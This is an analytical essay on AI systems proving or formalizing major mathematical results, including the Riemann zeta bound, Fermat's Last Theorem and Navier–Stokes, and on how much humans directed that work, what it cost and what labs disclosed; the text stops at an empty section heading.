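*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, avoids much of this uncertainty. Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 open conjectures in advance for their interest and difficulty. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

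| Test | Problems tried | Compute | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August results | About 500, according to a rumour | $200 to $2,000 per success | 10 |
| Adamczewski and Bloom | 68, chosen in advance | At most $300 and 72 hours per attempt | 2 by GPT-6 Astra, none by four other models |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per success, on average | About 234 in full, 372 including partial results |

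The benchmark probably understates what the models can do. A model may find an argument but use up its budget while translating it into Lean, particularly if it first has to formalize standard theorems that Lean's library lacks. Bloom also chose from problems still open in August, after AI systems had solved several of the famous ones.

Adamczewski and Bloom's extra attempts with GPT-6 Astra are more informative about the value of longer runs. The model solved one of the two conjectures in all six attempts, sometimes for less than $100, and the other in all four. With larger budgets it solved three more conjectures, but only in some attempts.

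One of the three dates from 1931 and concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4, …, 2ⁿ⁻¹ form such a set, and the largest is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős asked whether the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra showed that for any positive fraction, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ, so the answer is no. The model succeeded in two of four attempts. One took 27 hours and cost $405, and the other took 84 hours and cost $1,384, so the $300 limit would have stopped both before they succeeded.

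Adamczewski and Bloom made 172 further attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures, and all of them failed. If the average chance of success had been 5 percent, the probability of every attempt failing would have been at most about one in 7,000. The true average was therefore probably much lower, and repeating the same kind of run is a poor strategy for these conjectures. All the attempts, including the successful ones, cost more than $220,000 in total.

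The benchmark gives little support to the idea that the remaining problems need a self-directed agent. Its agent could already delegate work to subagents, keep notes, and search an offline library of 476,000 papers. On an earlier benchmark of conjectures about number sequences, neither the library nor the more elaborate agent design improved on a basic agent with minimal tools. The model did make a difference. Under the same rules and budget, GPT-6 Astra solved conjectures that its predecessors did not. The numbers are small, but it solved two of the conjectures in every attempt, which suggests that this was more than luck.

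A high failure rate is also unsurprising for a fixed budget. Nobody expects one method to solve every open problem, and some of the conjectures may be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms. To show that long-horizon agency is needed, a self-directed system would have to solve the remaining problems at a similar cost. The fair comparison would be an ordinary run that continued for longer.

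### Prompts and hidden help

OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the October results. It also published summaries of the model's reasoning for those ten, and Leech and colleagues criticize it for calling the summaries reasoning traces. In August, as Willison notes, the company released a document in which the model reconstructed how it had found the proofs, but it kept the original reasoning private. Outsiders therefore can't check how much help most of the prompts contained or how many dead ends the model explored.

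By Gowers's measure, a prompt with ten bits of advice would save a model about a thousand blind attempts. Such advice would be a serious objection to the claim that the AI did everything by itself, but a much weaker one to the claim that a deep problem doesn't need a self-directed agent, because a proof found with a person's advice needed even less direction from the machine. The same applies when people write up the results or choose the list of problems.

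The exception is a hint that came from long research by an AI. If an AI explored a conjecture for a month and a person pasted the promising strategy it found into a fresh prompt, the final run would be short, but its compute figure would leave out the month of earlier work. OpenAI says that almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt, which makes this less likely. Publishing all the prompts would largely settle whether it happened.

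### The cost of training

Another expense never appears in the figure for a run. Before the model spends three hours on a conjecture, its developer has spent far more computing power on training it. If training cost T dollars, a run costs r dollars, and the model handles N questions in its lifetime, the full cost of each answer is

T/N + r

If T is $1 billion, dividing it among 372 theorems gives about $2.7 million each, at least 2,700 times what the run itself cost. Dividing it among a billion questions of all kinds gives one dollar each. The smaller figure is more appropriate for a general-purpose model, which its developer would have trained anyway.

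Mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany et al., 2026) explains that because formal proofs can be checked automatically, developers can generate huge numbers of problems and use the results as feedback. A model may therefore have practised on more proofs than any person could read. This practice makes each step of a proof more likely to succeed, which can vastly reduce the number of attempts needed. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher quoted in eWeek, says that most real-world decisions offer neither right-or-wrong feedback nor endless practice, so short runs may not work as well outside mathematics.

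Training takes months, but it isn't long-horizon research agency. People choose the data, pay for the machines and decide when to stop, and the model doesn't spend that time pursuing one theorem. The distinction would be less clear if a developer included an open conjecture among the training problems. The model could then fail at it thousands of times during training and learn enough to solve it later in a short run. The search would have been long, even though the developer still controlled it. To find out whether this happened, readers would need a list of the training problems as well as the prompt.

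### What should laboratories disclose?

The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the Leiden Declaration, which a working group of mathematicians and other scholars published in June 2026. The declaration asks researchers to include a section on tools and computational resources in their papers, credit the earlier work that made a result possible, and take full responsibility for correctness. It expects the same of companies that work with mathematicians. It also objects to announcing results in press releases or blog posts without the information others need to evaluate them.

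They disagree with OpenAI about authorship. The declaration reserves credit for people because AI systems draw on a large amount of human work. OpenAI replied in August that claiming human authorship for a proof an AI had generated entirely would be misleading. OpenAI's practice is more useful for finding out how much a system did by itself, provided the company also describes the human contribution.

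Before the October release, OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, whose members include Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. The company says it drew on the group's public recommendations. It published the number of problems attempted, estimates of the compute used and the ten reasoning summaries, along with rules for revising and citing the papers. The group's guidelines also cover where such results should appear, and OpenAI was still looking for a host run by the mathematical community. The group stressed that its advice was not an endorsement. In a statement quoted by The Express Tribune, it called the release "the beginning, not the completion" of the process of human understanding.

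In a lecture earlier in 2026, Tao complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and rarely disclose costs or human guidance. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems. The October release partly addresses the complaint about failures, since its total of 4,000 gives a success rate, but it doesn't identify which attempts failed. A list of every attempt, with its prompt, length and outcome, would show whether the hardest problems in the release took three hours or whether a few took weeks.

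## What did teams of agents working for days add?

For three efforts in August and September 2026, AI companies published much of what the October release leaves out, including who gave the instructions, how the agents shared results and how many tokens they used. In each effort, a team of agents worked for days, which looks more like a self-directed research program than a single prompt does.

### The August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis

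Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, which are agents launched by another agent. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it made progress on a related question.

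Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. Claude raised that figure to 67.2 percent in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026), which names Claude as its author and also shows that this share of the zeros is simple, meaning not repeated. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed a new idea and that this result seemed to provide one.

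Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* reconstructs the second session. One instance of Claude, the coordinator, talked with Sumner and launched the subagents, but did almost no mathematics. It wrote each subagent a brief with a target, some earlier reports to read and usually a forecast of the outcome. The subagent saw only the brief and those reports, worked alone and sent back its own report. Most briefs also required a test on functions that resemble zeta but violate the hypothesis, because an argument that also works for those functions must be wrong.

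Two of the 60 subagents produced the key ideas. Another 30 either failed to make progress or never started because Sumner interrupted the launch. Thirteen checked arguments, one searched the literature and one wrote the paper. Anthropic's announcement credits the remaining 13 with contributing ideas to the two successful agents, but the detailed account says that only six of them helped the paper, while seven worked on side results or research tools.

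The first session had run about 1,000 short-lived agents and left a list of 106 ideas that survived an initial test. The coordinator read the list, concluded that none of the ideas was a partial proof, and from then on used it only to tell subagents what not to repeat.

### How the new bound came about

The successful line of work began when a subagent called R4 tried and failed to construct a mathematical object that would make the hypothesis automatically true. R4 found that a quantity that had to be positive for the construction to work was negative along a fifth to two fifths of the critical line in the ranges it tested. The coordinator reported this to Sumner and then did nothing with it for twelve hours.

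When Sumner asked for more ideas, the coordinator returned to R4's result. It suggested studying the signs of a matrix that one can compute from the primes alone but that also contains information about the zeros. Zeros off the line should produce negative directions in this matrix, so a limit on how many negative directions there are might also limit how many such zeros exist. The coordinator gave the task to a subagent called E2.

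E2 soon found that the plan led nowhere, because the matrix had no negative directions in any range it could compute. It then counted the positive directions instead. Take a long stretch of the critical line, and let A be the number of different zeros on it, B the number of mirrored pairs off it at the same heights, and N the total number of zeros. Each zero on the line adds at most one positive direction to the matrix. So does each pair off the line, although a pair counts as two zeros. If there are P positive directions, then

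P ≤ A + B and N ≥ A + 2B, so A ≥ 2P − N

Information about the primes shows that P is at least about three quarters of N, so at least half of the zeros are on the line. This is already more than the old record of 41.6 percent.

According to Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found*, E2 took 3 hours and 34 minutes. It had no internet access, but it recalled a published theorem by four mathematicians that supplied the information it needed about the primes. As with the unit distance conjecture, people had already done an important part of the work.

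Sumner next told the coordinator to push the bound to two thirds, a target the coordinator had predicted three minutes earlier. A second subagent received a correct diagnosis of where E2's argument lost information and a wrong prediction of how to recover it. After about three hours, the subagent found a different way and wrote a five-line proof of the central inequality to disk. Four minutes later, an infrastructure error stopped it. The coordinator found the file, checked the proof and restarted the subagent, which reached two thirds after eleven more minutes.

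The two decisive subagents worked for about seven hours in total. Neither had to sustain a plan for half a day, because the coordinator passed R4's obstruction to E2 and E2's proof to the second subagent. The team added a broad search, in which one failure among dozens proved useful, and independent criticism. Referees who had not seen one another's reports found a gap in E2's write-up and repaired it.

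Sumner decided to continue, sometimes against the coordinator's advice. At the start, the coordinator told him that it could not fix the lack of a partial proof "by believing harder". When the first two waves of subagents all ran into the same obstacle, Sumner took it as a sign of momentum, but the coordinator replied that finding an obstacle is different from finding a way past it. His later messages were mostly variants of "keep going". They involved little supervision, but he still controlled when to stop, and without them the attempt would probably have ended early. The persistence that Soares thinks long tasks require therefore came partly from a person with no special knowledge of the subject.

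The coordinator was also cautious about claims of success. When E2 reported its bound, the coordinator told Sumner it expected the claim to be wrong. One referee later gave the whole two-thirds result only about a 40 percent chance of being right, and the coordinator finally recommended that a person read the paper. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, mathematicians at Anthropic, then validated the argument, and Claude produced a Lean proof with another employee.

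Claude compiled the detailed history from the session's logs, and no person edited it. The transcript of E2's work supports the account of the first breakthrough but omits the model's private reasoning.

### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

The second effort targeted Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles and Taylor had completed their proof in the 1990s, but nobody had written all of it in a form that a computer could check. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a community project to do this since 2024, on a five-year grant.

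Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, set out to see how far Claude could get in formalising Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents finished the formalisation in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Peng occasionally told the agents what to prioritise, such as a theorem of Barry Mazur's. Otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote all the other statements and proofs, and reviewed one another's work.

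The first attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform Peng's group had built with collaborators. DAPLab (2026), the group's laboratory at Columbia, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs.

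Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain why a set of shared files doesn't work well for a large team. When one agent changes a lemma, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, and agents who edit the same file get in one another's way. On Prove2Me the work goes as follows:

1. An agent submits a statement in Lean, which nobody can change afterwards.
2. Another agent proves it on the assumption that certain lemmas hold, even if nobody has proved those lemmas yet.
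3. Each unproved lemma becomes a separate task. An agent can work on it without loading the theorem that needs it.
4. When agents have proved all the lemmas, the platform marks the original statement as proved.

Every accepted proof is a checkpoint, and the open statements serve as a plan. An agent that has forgotten everything about the project can look at the tree and choose something to prove next, so the agents didn't have to remember a plan for all 11 days. Anthropic says this was especially helpful against "memory degradation".

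The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* concludes that the Prove2Me platform was the only thing that changed between failure and success. That is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the failed attempts used the same model, number of agents or instructions. Chen and colleagues are more careful about their own, smaller projects. On Prove2Me, six agents formalized a textbook in 13 days on two consumer subscriptions, for about $400. An earlier project without the platform used 30,000 agents and about $100,000 to produce slightly less Lean code. Chen and colleagues note that the newer project also had better models, that the two books differ, and that the costs were not calculated on the same basis.

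The agents' reviews of one another mattered because Lean can't detect that an unproved lemma is false. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that one case was harmless. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone started a proof. On the ninth day, the agents found and corrected a false statement, then proved the whole branch of the tree that depended on it in less than three hours.

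The agents were much worse at estimating how long things would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, a step they had expected to take weeks took two hours and sixteen minutes. If the agents had controlled their own compute budget and relied on such estimates, they might have asked for far too much compute or given up on steps they could soon have finished.

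Because the agents worked separately, they also duplicated a lot of work. By Claude's own assessment after the run, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement from another file word for word. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. A person writing the whole proof would have noticed the repetition, but each agent only had to complete its own task.

On August 17 the platform marked the run's main theorem as proved, and an agent warned its human colleagues not to call it finished until an independent recheck succeeded. The team then recompiled every proof outside the platform, and a second checker accepted the result. In *FLT*, a post on his blog Xena, Buzzard congratulated the company and noted that this was the last theorem on a 20-year-old list of 100 formalization challenges.

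Buzzard also says, in The Next Web's report, that the formalization adds nothing to the mathematics. The agents followed a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor, which gave them the main lemmas and a route known to reach the theorem. They still had to invent definitions and fill in thousands of steps that the exposition leaves to the reader. The run is strong evidence that agents can keep a very large project coherent for 11 days if the plan is stored outside them. It is much weaker evidence about how to find a deep proof, because people had already done most of the searching.

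### Navier–Stokes: which version fell?

OpenAI's September effort combined an open problem with a far larger team. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity u and pressure p change over time. For a fluid of constant density, with viscosity ν and an external force f, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f and ∇ · u = 0

The first equation is Newton's second law for a fluid, and the second is the condition that the fluid can't be compressed. The Millennium problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. Proving any one of four official statements counts as a solution. Under statements A and B, a flow with no external force always stays smooth, either in infinite space (A) or in a repeating box (B). Under statements C and D, a flow can break down in those same two settings, and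 a smooth external force is allowed.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its speed becomes infinite in finite time although its total energy stays finite.

The force has to be smooth because otherwise the problem would be easy. One could choose an incompressible flow that breaks down and set f to whatever balances the first equation. Normally f would then become infinite along with the flow, so the singularity would come from an infinite force. OpenAI's solution is a spinning vortex that shrinks and stretches into a thin strand. Its acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth. The theorem doesn't determine whether a flow with no external force can break down.

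The approach built on earlier work by human mathematicians. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had built singular flows by combining infinitely many smooth layers, but the combined force was not smooth. The remaining step was to make that force smooth.

### How OpenAI ran the team

OpenAI's staff chose the problem after hearing a rumour on September 1 that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They decided to try a new internal model on all the open ones, plus a few other important problems and some easier related ones. They split the agents into groups whose members could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, they gave some groups the versions that require proving smoothness and others the versions that require proving breakdown.

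The first major result concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without the viscosity term νΔu. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that a flow governed by these equations can develop a singularity with no external force. Leaving out viscosity makes a singularity easier to produce, because viscosity tends to smooth out a flow, but the lack of a force makes it harder.

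This result led the staff to judge Navier–Stokes the most promising of the remaining problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler solution into the agents' prompts. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

The staff also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, the staff used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed these on in new prompts. The group that solved the problem had received such guidance and had about 10,000 agents working at the same time. It finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours formalizing and verifying the proof in Lean.

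The agents produced the ideas that Codex collected, and nobody outside the run told them how to build the vortex. But people decided which results to share between groups, which problem should get the most compute and when to change the model. OpenAI says little about how the agents divided the work within a group, so it is unclear whether they followed one plan or thousands of loosely connected ones.

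After the Euler result, the team grew, the model improved, and the prompts included the solution to a closely related problem. OpenAI hasn't reported what a small team with the same model and prompts would have achieved. If each agent had a 0.03 percent chance of finding the proof on its own, there would be about a 95 percent chance that at least one of 10,000 agents would find it without exchanging any messages. Merging insights probably helped, but we can't tell how much from the success of one large team.

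Priority is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, using Claude and Codex, and had proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that it later traced to them. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had pursued a direction it learned about from his and Alpöge's work, and whether their private Codex material had contributed.

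OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and it recognises their priority on the Euler result with a force. It says de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. If it did help, some of the search took place during the pair's year of work, outside the 88 hours. Even the rumour gave a hint, because it suggested that AI could solve problems of this kind.

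### What the work cost

A team of 10,000 agents working for 88 hours does at most 880,000 agent-hours of work, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent.

The true figure is probably lower, because the staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes only after the Euler result. The Euler run took about 50 hours and can't have started before the first launch, which leaves at most 38 hours after it. If the full team existed only during that time, it worked at most 380,000 agent-hours, or about 43 years. The much smaller Euler team worked about 5,000 agent-hours, or roughly seven months.

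Tokens are a better guide to cost. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million. The Next Web gives the same price for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to the model behind the Fermat proof.

| Effort | Team | Elapsed time | Output tokens | Cost at $50 per million |
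|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeta bound | About 60 subagents in the second session | A day and a half for the second session | 31 million over both sessions | $1,550 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Dozens of agents | 11 days | 6 billion | $300,000 |
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 agents | 88 hours | 130 billion | $6.5 million |

These figures are illustrations, since neither company paid list price for its own unreleased model. They also leave out the cost of the tokens the agents read, which could be large for a team that sent 2.7 million messages. Still, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computation cost several million dollars, which is consistent with the last figure.

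The Navier–Stokes run used about 4,200 times as many tokens as the zeta effort, but its 130 billion tokens were spread across 10,000 agents, an average of 13 million each. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that an average result in the October release took 1 to 20 million tokens, so the average Navier–Stokes agent wrote about as much as an ordinary single-prompt run. It also sent about 270 messages, or roughly one for every 48,000 tokens.

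The zeta effort was also small by this comparison. It used 31 million tokens across two sessions and more than a thousand agents, which is only about one and a half times the top of that range. A system that uses many agents and takes several days hasn't necessarily done more work than a single agent could do in one run.

### Calendar time or total work?

None of the three efforts ran for the weeks or months that long-horizon agency requires, though the Fermat run came close. The Navier–Stokes run far exceeded that requirement if measured by total work instead of calendar time. Both measures have a drawback.

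Calendar time depends on how many machines a company can use at once. If the Navier–Stokes work could be split up perfectly, 1,000 agents would have needed about 37 days for the same 880,000 agent-hours, and 100 agents about a year. The slower versions would look more like long-horizon research, even if the agents planned no further ahead and the same people made the same decisions. Calendar time also includes delays. R4's useful result went unused for twelve of the 38 hours between Sumner's first message of the second session and the final draft of the zeta paper.

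Total work has the opposite problem, because it adds up unrelated attempts. If the 10,000 agents had each worked on a separate proof and only one had succeeded, the total would still be about 100 years. The total is the right measure for a company that has to pay for all the attempts, but a poor measure of how long any system pursued a line of research.

A better measure of the horizon is the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding machines can't shorten such a chain much, and each result has to reach the next step somehow. For the zeta bound, the chain ran from R4's obstruction to the coordinator's new question, then to E2's count of positive directions, and then to the inequality that gave two thirds. The coordinator passed the results along, with a few prompts from Sumner. In the Fermat run, results passed through the tree on Prove2Me, and the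 chain was far longer but followed a route that people had already mapped.

The Navier–Stokes chain is harder to measure without the agents' messages, but it can't have been a century long. It lasted at most 88 hours. Partway through, OpenAI's staff looked at the Euler proof and decided what the agents should work on next.

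## How was the Riemann hypothesis proved, and who directed the work?

Anthropic published a session log for its August result on the zeta function, but it does not appear to have published one for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The main evidence of how the proof came about is a four-page announcement by Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic. It is one participant's account, and his employer makes Claude. But Alpöge is specific about dates and frank about what he did not understand, which gives a fairly clear picture of who made the major decisions.

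### Forty-one days or several months?

The announcement includes a rough timeline that Claude compiled. Mowshowitz notes that it starts with OpenAI's release on October 6 and ends with the generalized Riemann hypothesis on November 16. The generalized hypothesis makes the same claim about Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and track particular kinds of primes, such as those ending in 7.

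| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| October 6 | OpenAI releases an argument that uses a determinant, and Alpöge recognises a weak form of a classical method |
| October 9 | Alpöge and Claude study a kind of differentiation on special elliptic curves |
| October 19–20 | They work from a model problem over finite fields and settle on a particular sum over primes |
| November 16 | They reach the generalized Riemann hypothesis |
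| November 20 | Alpöge publishes the Lean proof |

Other accounts describe a longer effort. According to a report that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from single prompts.

The 41 days and the months probably refer to different periods. The 41 days cover only the steps of this one argument, but Alpöge had been working with Claude since at least July. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he used it that month to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about polynomials. He had been preparing since he was a student, when he planned to work on the Riemann hypothesis decades later and tried to learn every tool he might one day recognise in it.

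None of these figures shows how long Claude ever worked without a message from Alpöge.

### What OpenAI's October release contributed

The best-known number theory result in OpenAI's release was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the theorem that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. If we ignore constants, the theorem guarantees that Riemann's estimate of the number of primes below, for example, 10¹⁰⁰ is correct to roughly the first ten digits, whereas the full hypothesis guarantees more than 45.

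Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026). The proof surprised experts because it introduced no new concepts. It connected known ideas, some from earlier work by Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology.

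Alpöge's timeline starts with a less noticed argument in the same release, which uses a determinant, a number computed from a square grid of other numbers. By his account, a stronger result in the release had already surpassed this argument's result. That stronger result was probably the quasi-Riemann theorem. But he recognised the weaker argument's method and saw which ingredient it lacked.

The quasi-Riemann proof may have supplied ideas too, but Alpöge puts the determinant's contribution first. He praises OpenAI for including it. If the company had published only its strongest theorems, he might not have had this starting point. The published argument worked as a saved result passed between two competing companies, though neither planned it.

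### Stepanov's method

The method that Alpöge recognised proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis in finite number systems. The simplest of these is clock arithmetic with a prime number q of hours. Take a polynomial f(x), such as x³ + 2x + 1, and count the values of x from 0 to q − 1 for which f(x) is a nonzero square in that arithmetic. About half should qualify. In the 1940s André Weil proved that, apart from some trivial exceptions, the count differs from q/2 by at most a constant times √q. The Riemann hypothesis similarly limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to N to about √N.

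In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary way to prove such bounds. Call the count N.

1. Build a polynomial P that equals zero at every x in the count but is not zero everywhere.
2. Make each of these zeros a multiple zero. For example, (x − 3)² has a zero of multiplicity 2 at x = 3, because the factor x − 3 appears twice. Call the multiplicity M.
3. Compare the zeros with the degree of P. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros when one counts each zero as often as it repeats, so M · N ≤ D.

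The skill lies in keeping the degree low while raising the multiplicity. Stepanov's construction gives a bound of the form

N ≤ q/2 + aM + bq/M

where a and b depend on the degree of f but not on q. With M = 1 the last term is about as large as q, so the bound is worthless. With M close to √q, both error terms are about √q, as in Weil's theorem. If q is about a million and a and b are both 1, raising M from 1 to 1,000 cuts the error from about a million to about 2,000. The same bound applies to the values of x for which f(x) is not a square, which prevents N from being too small.

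Alpöge describes OpenAI's determinant argument as Stepanov's method without multiplicity, which corresponds to M = 1. To prove the Riemann hypothesis, he needed an analogue of a large M over the whole numbers.

That is difficult because the usual test for multiplicity uses derivatives. A polynomial has a zero of multiplicity at least 2 at a point if it and its derivative are both zero there. Whole numbers have no useful derivative. If a derivative D obeyed the usual rules for sums and products, applying the product rule to 1 = 1 × 1 would give D(1) = D(1) + D(1), so D(1) = 0. Every positive whole number is a sum of ones, so its derivative would be zero too, and every number would pass the test.

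### From a toy setting to a chain of theta lifts

Alpöge looked for a substitute in a toy setting, again over finite fields. He had a new and very short argument there for the theorems of Weil and Pierre Deligne, who extended Weil's result in the 1970s. It relies on the signs of two quantities. In outline, let S be a sum that one wants to show is small. An identity connects it with another quantity A and a remainder R:

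qA = Sᵏ + R

If qA and Sᵏ have opposite signs, R must account for the whole distance between them, so |Sᵏ| is at most |R|. A good bound on R therefore gives a good bound on S.

Alpöge searched for a determinant over the whole numbers with a similarly predictable sign. He and Claude found one among automorphic forms, which are functions with exceptional symmetry. It behaved like a zero of multiplicity 2.

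The next step was to raise the multiplicity with theta lifts. The simplest theta function is

θ(t) = 1 + 2(e^(−πt) + e^(−4πt) + e^(−9πt) + …)

and it has a hidden symmetry, θ(1/t) = √t · θ(t), which Riemann used in his study of the zeta function. A theta lift uses a more elaborate theta function, Θ(g, h), which depends on two sets of variables. It multiplies an automorphic form f(g) by Θ(g, h) and averages over g:

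F(h) = ∫ f(g) Θ(g, h) dg

The result is an automorphic form with a different group of symmetries, which can be lifted again. In the proof, each lift acts like some additional multiplicity, so a longer chain of lifts has the same effect as a larger M.

Claude suggested using a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X. Alpöge singles this out as the line that will astonish other mathematicians, though he adds that the length could hardly have been anything else. Stepanov's method needs a multiplicity of about √q. For primes up to a trillion, the chain has about a million lifts, but nobody has to compute them one at a time because the proof treats chains of every length together.

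*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated guide to the Lean code, explains how the chain leads to the theorem. The lifts, together with much other number theory, keep certain combinations of prime sums below about x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes. This bound holds for every x in certain long ranges from Y to Y^(3/2), which occur for arbitrarily large Y.

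The limit conflicts with any zero to the right of the critical line. A zero with real part σ adds a wave to the prime count with a height of about x^σ, and the wave repeats each time ln x grows by a fixed amount. Between Y and Y^(3/2), ln x grows by ½ ln Y, so this range contains many crests when Y is large. If σ is greater than 1/2, one can choose ε so small that the crests rise above the limit. Waves from several zeros could partly cancel, so the proof separates them with a Mellin transform, a relative of the Fourier transform. The zeta function's mirror symmetry then rules out zeros to the left of the line.

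According to the guide, nearly all of the difficulty is in the first step, the upper limit. Mathematicians understood the last two steps well, and checkers have confirmed them separately, assuming the limit holds.

### Who chose what

Alpöge chose the problem, recognised the value of OpenAI's argument, supplied the toy setting and steered the work towards the right analogue of it over the whole numbers. Claude then took over much of the mathematics. In a passage reproduced by Mowshowitz, Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He says Claude amazed him in this way tens of times, and the only example he gives in full is the length of the chain.

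Alpöge gives Claude the credit because, he says, he has little mastery of automorphic forms on the larger symmetry groups that the chain needs, and was out of his element once the lifts began to work. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reads the announcement as crediting Claude with the decisive idea of the chain. Alpöge's wording is slightly less clear-cut, since he writes that ideas from the toy setting led the two of them to examine chains of lifts, and attributes the length to Claude.

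Alpöge also suspects that he built strange and inefficient choices into the argument. If so, he had real control over its direction, because a person who only typed "keep going", as Jarred Sumner mostly did in August, would have made few such choices.

Alpöge's account is less reliable for the later stages. He says that where Claude was the expert, he is partly paraphrasing a summary that might make no sense. Radziwiłł, in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, complains of "nonsensical statements" in the announcement. We can reasonably trust Alpöge about his own decisions, but he could not follow everything Claude did between them.

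In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theorist's blog, Persiflage (2026) leaves the question of credit open. Persiflage thinks that Alpöge has been better than perhaps anyone else at getting new theorems out of AI, but can't tell how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more compute. Persiflage first compared him to someone who finds a book containing the proof and takes it off the shelf, but agreed, after a reader objected, that this made Alpöge's role seem too passive.

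Alpöge also decided when to publish. He asked Anthropic's leadership whether he could announce the result, and the timing was constrained, but he takes sole responsibility for not waiting longer. Claude seems to have had no part in that decision.

### Was it new mathematics?

Tao had expected a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. So far, this proof appears to rely on a new connection. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

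Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, tried to measure this breadth by sorting the Lean files into 35 fields of mathematics. The proof's steps are spread as widely as if they were divided evenly among 12 fields, and 29 percent of the links between steps connect different fields. Both figures are higher than for the four other proofs on his map, which include Fermat's Last Theorem and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The numbers are rough, because Zador is not a mathematician and his software sorted the files mostly by file and theorem names.

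He compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess by searching huge numbers of moves. The comparison may describe how Claude worked on some steps, but it leaves out Alpöge's choice of analogy. In Gowers's terms, that choice was part of a string of hints, and nobody can tell how extensive the hints were without the prompts.

In this case, Tao's forecast of human-AI collaboration was more accurate than his forecast of the date, because a mathematician directed the research day to day. But Claude did more of the difficult mathematics than the word "tool" suggests.

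### Seventeen million lines

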